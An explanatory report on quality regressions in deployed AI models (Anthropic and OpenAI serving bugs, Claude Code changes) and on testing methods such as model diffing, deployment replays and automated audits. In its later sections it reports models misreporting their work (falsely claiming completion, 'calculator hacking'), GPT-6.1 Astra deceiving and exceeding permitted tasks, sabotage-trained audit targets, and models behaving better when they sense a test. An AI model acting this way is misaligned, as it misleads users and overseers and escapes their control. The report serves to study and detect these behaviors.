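On the evening of February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving answers that made no sense. Gizmodo reported that users posted screenshots of them, and OpenAI announced an investigation at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to an update meant to improve the user experience. A language model represents each token by a number, and the update introduced a bug in the step that chooses those numbers. The inference kernels, small programs that carry out the model's calculations, gave wrong results on some GPU configurations. Neighboring numbers can stand for unrelated tokens, so a slightly wrong number can put a meaningless word in a sentence.

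OpenAI had identified the problem seven minutes after announcing its investigation. A few ordinary prompts on each GPU configuration would probably have revealed it before release, since the gibberish was easy to recognize. A fault that leaves most answers readable can take much longer to find.

### Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August 2025 it introduced three separate bugs into the software that serves the model.

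On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. Anthropic reports that this routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing (the way requests are spread across servers) on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so one programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. The error was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests through Amazon and under 0.0004% through Google. Anthropic has not explained why these servers gave worse answers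 to short requests.

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. An optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might include a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. This corrupted some answers from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The bug that took the most work to understand was in how the TPU servers find the most likely tokens. The servers pick each token at random, but first discard the unlikely ones to avoid nonsense. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method for finding the top candidates, which should have made mistakes only among the least likely of them. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the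 most likely token.

Suppose a model assigns a 96% probability to "Paris" as the next word after "The capital of France is", 3% to "the" and 1% to "Lyon". If a fault removes "Paris" from the candidates and the software chooses between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, it will write "Lyon" a quarter of the time.

An older workaround had been hiding this bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround for that case. They later found a cause: some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the most likely token could differ between steps. In late August 2025, Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the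 number of requests a chip processes together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems that matched the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that either TPU bug affected.

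### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic tested changes to its servers with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then released them to a small group first. These checks had little chance of catching the routing error in its first weeks. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a benchmark score would have dropped by only 0.8 percentage points, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance.

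User complaints began in early August, but the company could not distinguish them from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's change in load balancing.

The first public explanation was also incomplete. In the notice that Willison reproduced, Anthropic described a fault that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and added that Opus 4 had the same problem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, did not list Opus 3 as affected by one of the issues until September 12. An Opus 3 user who read the first notice could reasonably have concluded that the bad answers they received had some other cause.

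Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens. It also promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working servers from broken ones, and continuous testing of the systems customers use. Outsiders compare log probabilities to detect silent changes. Comparing them across different kinds of server would also work, because it would reveal a missing top token even when the final answer is right.

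### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

The faults of 2026 were in the product layer. Claude Code controls what text Claude receives with each request and which settings apply, and three changes to it made the results worse. Anthropic says the changes also affected its general-purpose agent, Claude Cowork, and the kit developers use to build their own agents, but not the API.

| Change | In effect | Fault | Who could notice |
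|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Less reasoning on hard tasks | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Older reasoning deleted after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Deletion at every later turn instead of once | Users of the same models who returned to an idle session |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

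The effort setting controls how much Claude reasons. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster. Anthropic set the default to high when it added Opus 4.6 in February, and some users found Claude thinking for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In the company's tests, Claude was much faster at medium effort on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4 and explained the change in a message inside the program.

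Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on April 7 the company restored the high default. This is a borderline case of behavioral regression because Anthropic chose the setting and expected slightly weaker answers. But it misjudged how much users would mind, and later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

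The fault in deleting old reasoning was clearly unintended. Claude keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to include the conversation so far and Claude's earlier reasoning. Processing all of this again takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic caches the processed text, but the cached copy is gone after a long break. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation left idle for an hour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the next message would use a significant part of the user's allowance.

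On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it repeated the delete instruction on every later turn, so the API kept only the most recent block of reasoning each time.

Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch, and Claude works out that it must not change a certain file because another program depends on it. Ten minutes later, the bug would have deleted that reasoning. Claude could still see which files it had edited but not why it had avoided this one, so it might change the file. Users described forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also kept the conversation from matching the stored copy, so the servers had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their allowance faster than expected.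 It fixed the bug on April 10, in version 2.1.101.

Anthropic added word limits to the system prompt because its next model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. Claude could write up to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 100 words in a final answer. As worded, only the limit on final answers had an exception for tasks that required more detail. The limits went live with Opus 4.7 on April 16, and Anthropic removed them four days later. The company says the limits, combined with other changes to the prompt, lowered the quality of the code, but it does not explain how. One plausible reason is that Claude uses the text between tool calls to work things out. Anthropic also writes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

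### How three partial faults looked like one decline

A programmer who always chose high effort and finished each session in one sitting would have noticed nothing until April 16. A second, who kept the default effort level and left sessions open overnight, would have had weaker reasoning from March 4 and also forgetfulness from March 26. Their results should have improved on April 7 and April 10, then worsened on April 16. A third, who used only the API, would have had no trouble. If the three had compared notes in late March, they would have disagreed about whether anything had changed.

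Opus 4.7 also launched with safety classifiers that blocked some harmless requests, which gave people another reason to complain that week. Anthropic had begun investigating the reports in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

### An AMD director's log analysis

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that on April 2 she filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates." TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

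Her analysis covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 reasoning blocks and 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the full results of an analysis with the same counts.

| Measure | January 30 – February 12 | February 13 – March 7 | March 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
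| Visible changes of mind, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The first two measures are better evidence than an impression because they are counts of what Claude did. Claude appeared to be editing files without reading them first far more often, which is likely to break something.

The analysis also estimates how much Claude was reasoning. From early March, Claude Code increasingly left the reasoning text out of its local files, but each reasoning block still carried a code called a signature. In 7,146 blocks that had both the text and the signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February and 600 after March 12.

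These dates only partly fit Anthropic's explanation. Most of the drop in reading came in February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort, and the caching bug did not exist until after the last period in the table. InfoQ therefore overstates the fit when it says the symptoms align closely with the three causes. Cherny, who replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to another change, Claude Code's switch to adaptive thinking when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9. With adaptive thinking, the model determines how long to reason. He added that hiding the reasoning affected only what users saw.

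Opus 4.6 was also a new model. The analysis's two-week baseline includes days before February 9, so part of the decline may come from the new weights rather than from Claude Code.

The logs have several other weaknesses. They come from one user's work on four related projects. Claude had deleted most of that user's January logs, and the baseline was unstable even in the surviving ones, where the number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the week of January 26 to 6.3 the next week. The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects, and API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. An agent working on unfamiliar code, or with less supervision, might need more correction even if Claude had not changed.

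The most quoted figure, and the least convincing, comes from a script the user wrote to detect when Claude tried to stop early, avoid responsibility for an error or ask for needless permission. It caught 173 cases in the 17 days after March 8 and none before. But the user added each phrase to the script after seeing Claude use it, so the script may not have existed when the count was zero. The category counts also add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, not 173. The mismatch may be because Claude produced the analysis, which ended with a plea to restore its ability to think.

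Anthropic found at least one problem that its later report left out. In another exchange on Hacker News, Cherny described reading five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning to some turns and suggested switching it off. One person replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts still got poor results. Adaptive thinking is a plausible cause of some of the February decline, but nobody has published a controlled comparison.

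### Did Anthropic do it to save money?

Many users thought Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports speculation that the company wanted the capacity for its stronger model, Mythos. The suspicion rested mainly on motive and timing. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes an industry short of chips, with hourly GPU prices up 48% and Anthropic's API available only 98.95% of the time. Anthropic had also briefly tested removing Claude Code from its cheaper plan for about 2% of new subscribers, according to Fortune (2026).

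Anthropic told Axios that the lower effort setting had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power or with Mythos. Its April report added, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Outsiders cannot verify the company's motives, but the details support part of its account. Anthropic told users about the lower setting and let them change it, which makes a secret attempt to weaken the product unlikely. The caching bug made the servers do extra work, so it would not have saved money.

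However, cost clearly played some part in the decisions. Cherny described medium effort as a good compromise between intelligence, speed and cost, and the cache change was meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Anthropic presents these as savings for users, whose allowances would last longer. If the changes had worked as intended, they would also have reduced the load on its servers. InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought latency was just a convenient excuse. Anthropic's account partly confirms the suspicion that it gave up some quality to save computing, but there is no good evidence that it hid a deliberate downgrade.

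The log analysis also tested whether Claude reasoned less at busy times. Estimated reasoning was 9.8% longer at off-peak hours than during the working day before March 8, and 17.7% shorter afterwards. Simple rationing by load would produce the opposite change, but the analysis still attributes the change to load because some evening hours looked poor. Its highest hourly figure, for 1 a.m., came from only 13 blocks.

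Fortune reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. The company had answered early complaints by pointing to the effort setting, which was correct for some people but did not help anyone affected by the caching bug. Even after the report, its developer account, ClaudeDevs, wrote that "the models themselves didn't regress" (quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*). This was probably true of the weights, but the product people were using had got worse.

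### What the tests missed

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. Many employees were using an internal build for trying out new features. A company-only experiment with message queuing made the bug hard to reproduce internally. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Confirming the cause took more than a week.

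The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. Idle sessions were common for Willison, who had 11 open when he read the report and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Automated tests usually miss this state because they run from start to finish without a break.

A test for this fault would install the same build that customers get, start a session, move the program's clock forward by more than an hour and send several more messages. It would then check each request for the reasoning that should still be there and fail if a single block was missing, so nobody would have to judge the quality of an answer. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build, which should help, but only if some of them also leave sessions idle.

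Anthropic also ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving the reviewer access to more repositories. This is only one bug, though, and Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only during the investigation, removing individual lines of the prompt to measure their effect. One evaluation showed a drop of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If a company runs enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but seeing the same drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

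A loss this small is hard to detect. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. With 50 tasks, the score has to change by about 13.8% before chance is an unlikely explanation. The threshold is 4.8% with 350 tasks and 2.3% with 1,400. By the same reasoning, it would take 800 to 900 tasks for a 3% drop to pass the threshold, and about twice as many to catch one reliably. The word limits were in place for four days, and the tracker would have run about 200 tasks in that time.

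Anthropic plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It will also restrict instructions written for one model to that model, which would have protected users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from limits meant for Opus 4.7. The evaluations have to go through Claude Code, because tests that sent prompts straight to the API would have missed all three faults.

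Lowering the default effort was a different kind of mistake, since Anthropic's tests had detected a small loss. That loss may have fallen mostly on difficult work, where an overall average would hide it. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and unaffected, while success on the other 10% falls from 60% to 45%. The overall score drops by only 1.5 percentage points, but someone who gives Claude only hard tasks will notice at once. Testers should therefore report results for long and difficult tasks separately. For any change that might reduce intelligence, Anthropic has promised a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which the change runs for a time before reaching more users. Both would limit the damage from a misjudged setting if someone compares results for users with and without it.

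Some users still had complaints after the fixes. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after April 20, and others who noticed that Claude Code was handing parts of a job to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. This delegation is visible only in a detailed log. In an automated process, where nobody reads the intermediate steps, a weaker model's mistake may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

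### Similar reports about Codex

OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025 and found no single clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) blames several smaller faults together with gradual shifts in behavior. Some of these shifts were encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?* reports that OpenAI retired some older hardware, refined compaction and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off. Removing a flag halves the number of combinations that testers would have to cover.

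OpenAI's investigation may have missed a fault in Codex's command-line program. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user called johnzfitch dates the fault to a release of October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. He reported the cause in January 2026, with benchmarks and instructions for reproducing it, and he links to OpenAI's correction. This is his own account, and it does not establish how much of the earlier trouble the fault explains.

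In May 2026, users complained that GPT-5.5 had become worse in Codex. AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, as saying on May 15 that his team was investigating. The next day he announced that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" the decline.

Status pages are an unreliable way to count such cases because companies use the same words for different problems. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice from November 27, concerned requests that failed with an error, though its title sounds like a report of worse answers. Anthropic deployed a fix within minutes of posting the notice.

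## Testing for changes nobody has named yet

Anyone who knows that a chatbot overuses the word "goblin" can easily count how often it appears. OpenAI added the word to its checks in November 2025 only because a researcher had come across a few examples. Before a release, nobody knows whether the next fault will be an odd metaphor, a missing function or a refusal to answer in Russian, or can write a separate test for every possible fault.

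A simple test would often have caught a past failure, but the developer would have had to pick that test from thousands of others without knowing which one mattered. Some newer methods don't require anyone to name the failure in advance. They look for any difference between the old and new versions, or for anything wrong in a large sample of the new version's answers, and people then judge the findings.

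### Why ordinary regression tests fit badly

Ma and colleagues explain that a regression test for a language model can fail when nothing has changed, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, sometimes even at a temperature of zero. A new failure therefore doesn't reliably mean that somebody has broken something, which would be the likely explanation in ordinary software.

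The result also depends on how the tester words the prompt, so a result from one wording may not hold for another. In an experiment on toxic comments, 55% of the updates helped some wordings of the instruction and hurt others. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, accuracy on general web comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with one that included two examples.

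Testing only the prompts on which a model seems unsure can miss many regressions. Ma and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times to measure the model's consistency, and 63.8% of the changes from right to wrong were on prompts where it was completely consistent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined a wider range of possible warning signs, including how far an update had shifted the model's output or internal activity on a prompt, and found none that worked universally.

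Testing groups of similar prompts is more reliable than testing single ones, but someone has to choose the groups. In the GitHub part of Ma and colleagues' data, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the total. They could see this because earlier work had labelled the discussions. Most collections of prompts lack such labels, and *CASPER* (2026) proposes a way to choose the groups automatically.

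### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

A more open-ended method is to give both versions the same requests and ask what is different about the answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a procedure that needs no access to the models' weights:

1. Take a random sample of real requests. The researchers used 1,000 from WildChat.
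2. Have both versions answer every request.
3. Give another language model each request with its two answers, and have it list the differences.
4. Group similar differences, and have a model summarize each group as a claim that someone can check, such as "the new version gives shorter answers". The researchers dropped a group if fewer than 65% of its differences pointed to the same version.
5. Check each claim on new requests, of which the researchers used 500. A model acting as judge gets the two answers in random order, with no information about which version wrote which, and picks the one that fits the claim better, or neither.
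6. Have people read examples of the claims that hold up and decide whether the change is for the worse.

The fifth step measures each claim's frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of requests where the judge finds the behavior. Accuracy is the share of those requests where the judge picks the version named in the claim. Suppose the claim is that the new version opens with a compliment. If the judge finds this behavior in 50 of the 500 pairs and picks the new version in 45 of those, the frequency is 10% and the accuracy is 90%.

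Some earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always in the new version scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every pair but points to the new version only 55% of the time. A tester looking for regressions would want to read about the rare behavior first, since it may be entirely new.

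Kempf and colleagues applied the procedure to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. They confirmed both increases by counting directly. Nobody had set the software to look for tables. Whether these changes are regressions depends on how people use the answers, as with the formatting marks around GPT-4's code.

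A discovery like this shows that the method can find something, but not how much it misses, so the researchers also tested it on two models that other teams had deliberately altered. One had learned to give risky financial advice. The method found the harmful advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of the test pairs. It also found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68 as a side effect. The other model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, without saying so. The method missed this and reported only side effects, such as less detailed answers. The researchers later found that few of the 1,000 requests gave the model an occasion to reveal the assumption.

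That is one success in two attempts, too few to estimate a success rate. The miss is still informative, because a comparison can reveal only behavior that the sampled requests trigger. A company that expects people to use its chatbot for medical advice or long programming jobs should add more requests of those kinds to the sample.

Another way to find differences between models is to use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognizable concept. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed different models' answers through a separate "reader" model and compared how often each feature was active. They found bigger differences this way than by asking a language model to describe the differences, and the method cost two to eight times less. For example, they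 found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method and found it about as accurate as the autoencoder method, but the two described changes differently. For the Gemini update, the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text, while the language model reported more tables. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for even finer differences, such as one model being better than another at producing "were" in phrases like "if you were". Details this small could help an engineer find a cause, but most users would never notice them.

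A company can also run a much cheaper check. *RADE* (2026) suggests recording only what kind of outcome each request gets, such as an answer, a refusal or a handover to a person, and calculating the share of requests for which it changes:

D = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)]

Here *x* is a randomly chosen request and *g* is the outcome under each version. If an update turns 30 answers into refusals and 10 refusals into answers across 1,000 requests, D is 4%. D doesn't show whether the update is good or bad, but the tester can read the 40 requests whose outcomes changed. This would have helped catch the effects of the classifiers in Opus 4.7, but not GPT-4o's flattery, because making an answer more flattering doesn't turn it into a refusal.

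Reading the answers can reveal faults that a score doesn't show. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one model wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and others returned empty data. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change in infrastructure, but a single failure could easily be chance.

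### How many answers a comparison needs

Chance is a problem for all these methods, and the number of answers needed to rule it out is often larger than people expect. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). To compare two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent tasks for each version is then about

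*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If an update lowers a coding agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, the formula gives about 2,900 tasks per version to detect the drop. The tasks have to be independent, so running the same 100 tasks 29 times would not work as well.

Suppose an odd word appears in 1 in 10,000 answers from the old version and 2.75 in 10,000 from the new one. The starting rate is an assumption, but the proportional increase is the same as OpenAI found for "goblin" after GPT-5.1. A tester would need about 96,000 answers from each version to detect the rise, and would expect to find the word about 10 times in the old version's answers and 26 times in the new version's. In a sample of 1,000, like the one that revealed Gemini's tables, the new version would most likely not use the word at all.

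Giving both versions the same tasks can considerably reduce the number of tasks needed, because neither version can get easier ones by chance. In the coding example, suppose 4% of tasks go from success to failure and 1% go from failure to success. The success rate still falls by three percentage points, but about 430 shared tasks are enough to detect the drop. If the update flips many more results in both directions, the reduction is smaller.

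Searching for unnamed changes also produces more false alarms than testing for one known fault. If a tester compares the rates of 10,000 different words at 5% significance, about 500 will appear to have changed by chance. Repeating the test on new requests, for only the words that stood out, would leave about 25 false alarms, a manageable number for the people who then have to read the examples. This is why the procedure of Kempf and colleagues checks its claims on requests that were not used to produce them.

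### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a large supply of realistic test prompts in its users' past conversations. In December 2025, its researchers described a way to use them, called "production evaluations", which they later studied in more detail as "deployment simulation". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random conversation with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the candidate model write the next reply. Another model searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and model graders count the known kinds. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations to check how well the simulation predicted its behavior.

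The researchers tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four versions of GPT-5. OpenAI had removed identifying information from the conversations. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content, lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work.

The researchers could compare the replays with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, for nine kinds of forbidden content. That test uses real requests that had caused trouble before. The three updates gave 27 cases in which a rate rose or fell. The table counts the predictions in the researchers' published results.

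| Outcome | Replayed conversations | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rises that the test predicted | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| False alarms (a predicted rise when the rate fell) | 2 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Right direction when the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

The replays caught no more of the rises overall, but they raised fewer false alarms and did much better on large changes. Challenging Prompts missed two sharp rises in extremist content because none of the models failed any of its prompts on that subject.

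The replays did less well when compared with simply assuming that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, they came closer to the real rate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and a statistical test found no overall advantage (*p* = 0.66). They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is encouraging, but a company cannot identify those categories until after the release, so it cannot know which forecasts to trust when deciding whether to launch.

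Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results, an unusual precaution against hindsight. The protection is imperfect because they improved the simulation and revised the predictions after the release, though still before seeing the outcomes. They also corrected some errors afterwards and write that the advantage over Challenging Prompts should therefore not count as confirmed.

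OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21 and concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional errors of this size make it hard to know whether a predicted increase is real or an artifact of the simulation.

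To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched the real ones, but some were far off, which meant the simulation differed from the live product. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic had a similar problem when its staff tested a different build of Claude Code from the one its customers used.

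Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can reveal a fault nobody has named. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automatic search would have found it before the release. But they ran the search after they already knew about it, and calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in that period. Finding one fault out of one is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%.

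The sample size limits how rare a behavior the search can find. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed they would detect anything that occurred at least 10 times in about 700,000 real conversations. A behavior with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur about 20 times on average in a sample that size, and fewer than 10 times in only about 1 sample in 200. They found no new kind of misbehavior at or above that rate. They were searching for misaligned behavior, though, so they might have missed a harmless habit such as mentioning goblins. OpenAI says the same replays could measure any property of a model's answers, but someone would have to request a search for changes in style.

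Replaying old conversations, unlike watching live ones, tests both versions of a chatbot on the same requests, so a change in what people ask can't be mistaken for an effect of the update. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt, and some from changes in what people ask. A company that compared this month's complaints with last month's could therefore blame an update for a change in its users.

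Replays are also harder for a model to recognize as tests, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would for a user. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of conventional tests.

The replayed conversations exclude business accounts, the API, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. Each replay covers only one reply, so it could miss a habit that builds up over a long exchange. For coding agents, the candidate model would need a copy of the user's files and tools, and letting an untested model use the real ones could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could work from the original session, the code and records of earlier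 tool use, a GPT-5.4-based checker could no longer tell the imitation from the real thing.

Outsiders can try the same method with public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used OpenAI's models to write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. The forecasts were much worse for agent-related misbehavior, which is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

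### Automated audits

A sample of ordinary conversations will rarely include the unusual situations in which a model might do something dangerous, so automated audits create them on purpose. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which an AI agent simulates a user and their environment and talks with the model under test over many turns. Another model then does a first analysis of the transcripts. Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and help with misuse.

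The starting instructions determine what Petri tests, so it falls between a test for a named fault and an open search. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures that make tests harder for models to detect. Anthropic later combined Petri with Bloom, which examines one chosen behavior in depth. It also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company would trust the results.

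Finding bad behavior in many models does not show how often an audit misses it. To test its own pre-release audit for misses, Anthropic ran it on three models it had trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones. With a human auditor involved, the audit identified all three sabotaging models and cleared both harmless ones, although those also raised some red flags. Anthropic reports that the automated agent working alone found only one of the three. The sabotage was not concealed, so the agent's detection rate would probably be lower for a subtle change. Both results are rough because they come from only five models, but they are a good reason to keep a human auditor involved.

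Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri's results with an open-ended search of WildChat replies, in which a judge looked for anything it considered misaligned. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs the same way. This is surprising because Petri is designed to find rare, serious failures, while WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats. One possible explanation is that everyday faults predict serious ones. Another is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults, which would make it less informative about serious failures. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

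### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release OpenAI withheld

OpenAI caught one regression before the public saw it. On September 28, 2026, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and other outlets summarized its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

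The same model had become better at finishing its work, something people had called GPT-4 lazy for failing to do. The improvement and the failure may be connected, because an agent that no longer gives up at the first obstacle may also get past one that somebody put there on purpose, such as a missing permission. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to strike the right balance. A test that measured only completed tasks would have made GPT-6.1 Astra look like a straightforward improvement.

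This case is weaker evidence for open-ended testing than it may seem, because both faults had been named before the tests began. OpenAI was already tracking whether its models lied about tools or claimed to have finished work they hadn't done. Its agents had also broken into Hugging Face's systems that July, so it had good reason to test whether a model stayed within its permissions. The case does show that a company can hold back a more capable model because of how it behaves. None of the reports includes the failure rates or the threshold, so outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was.

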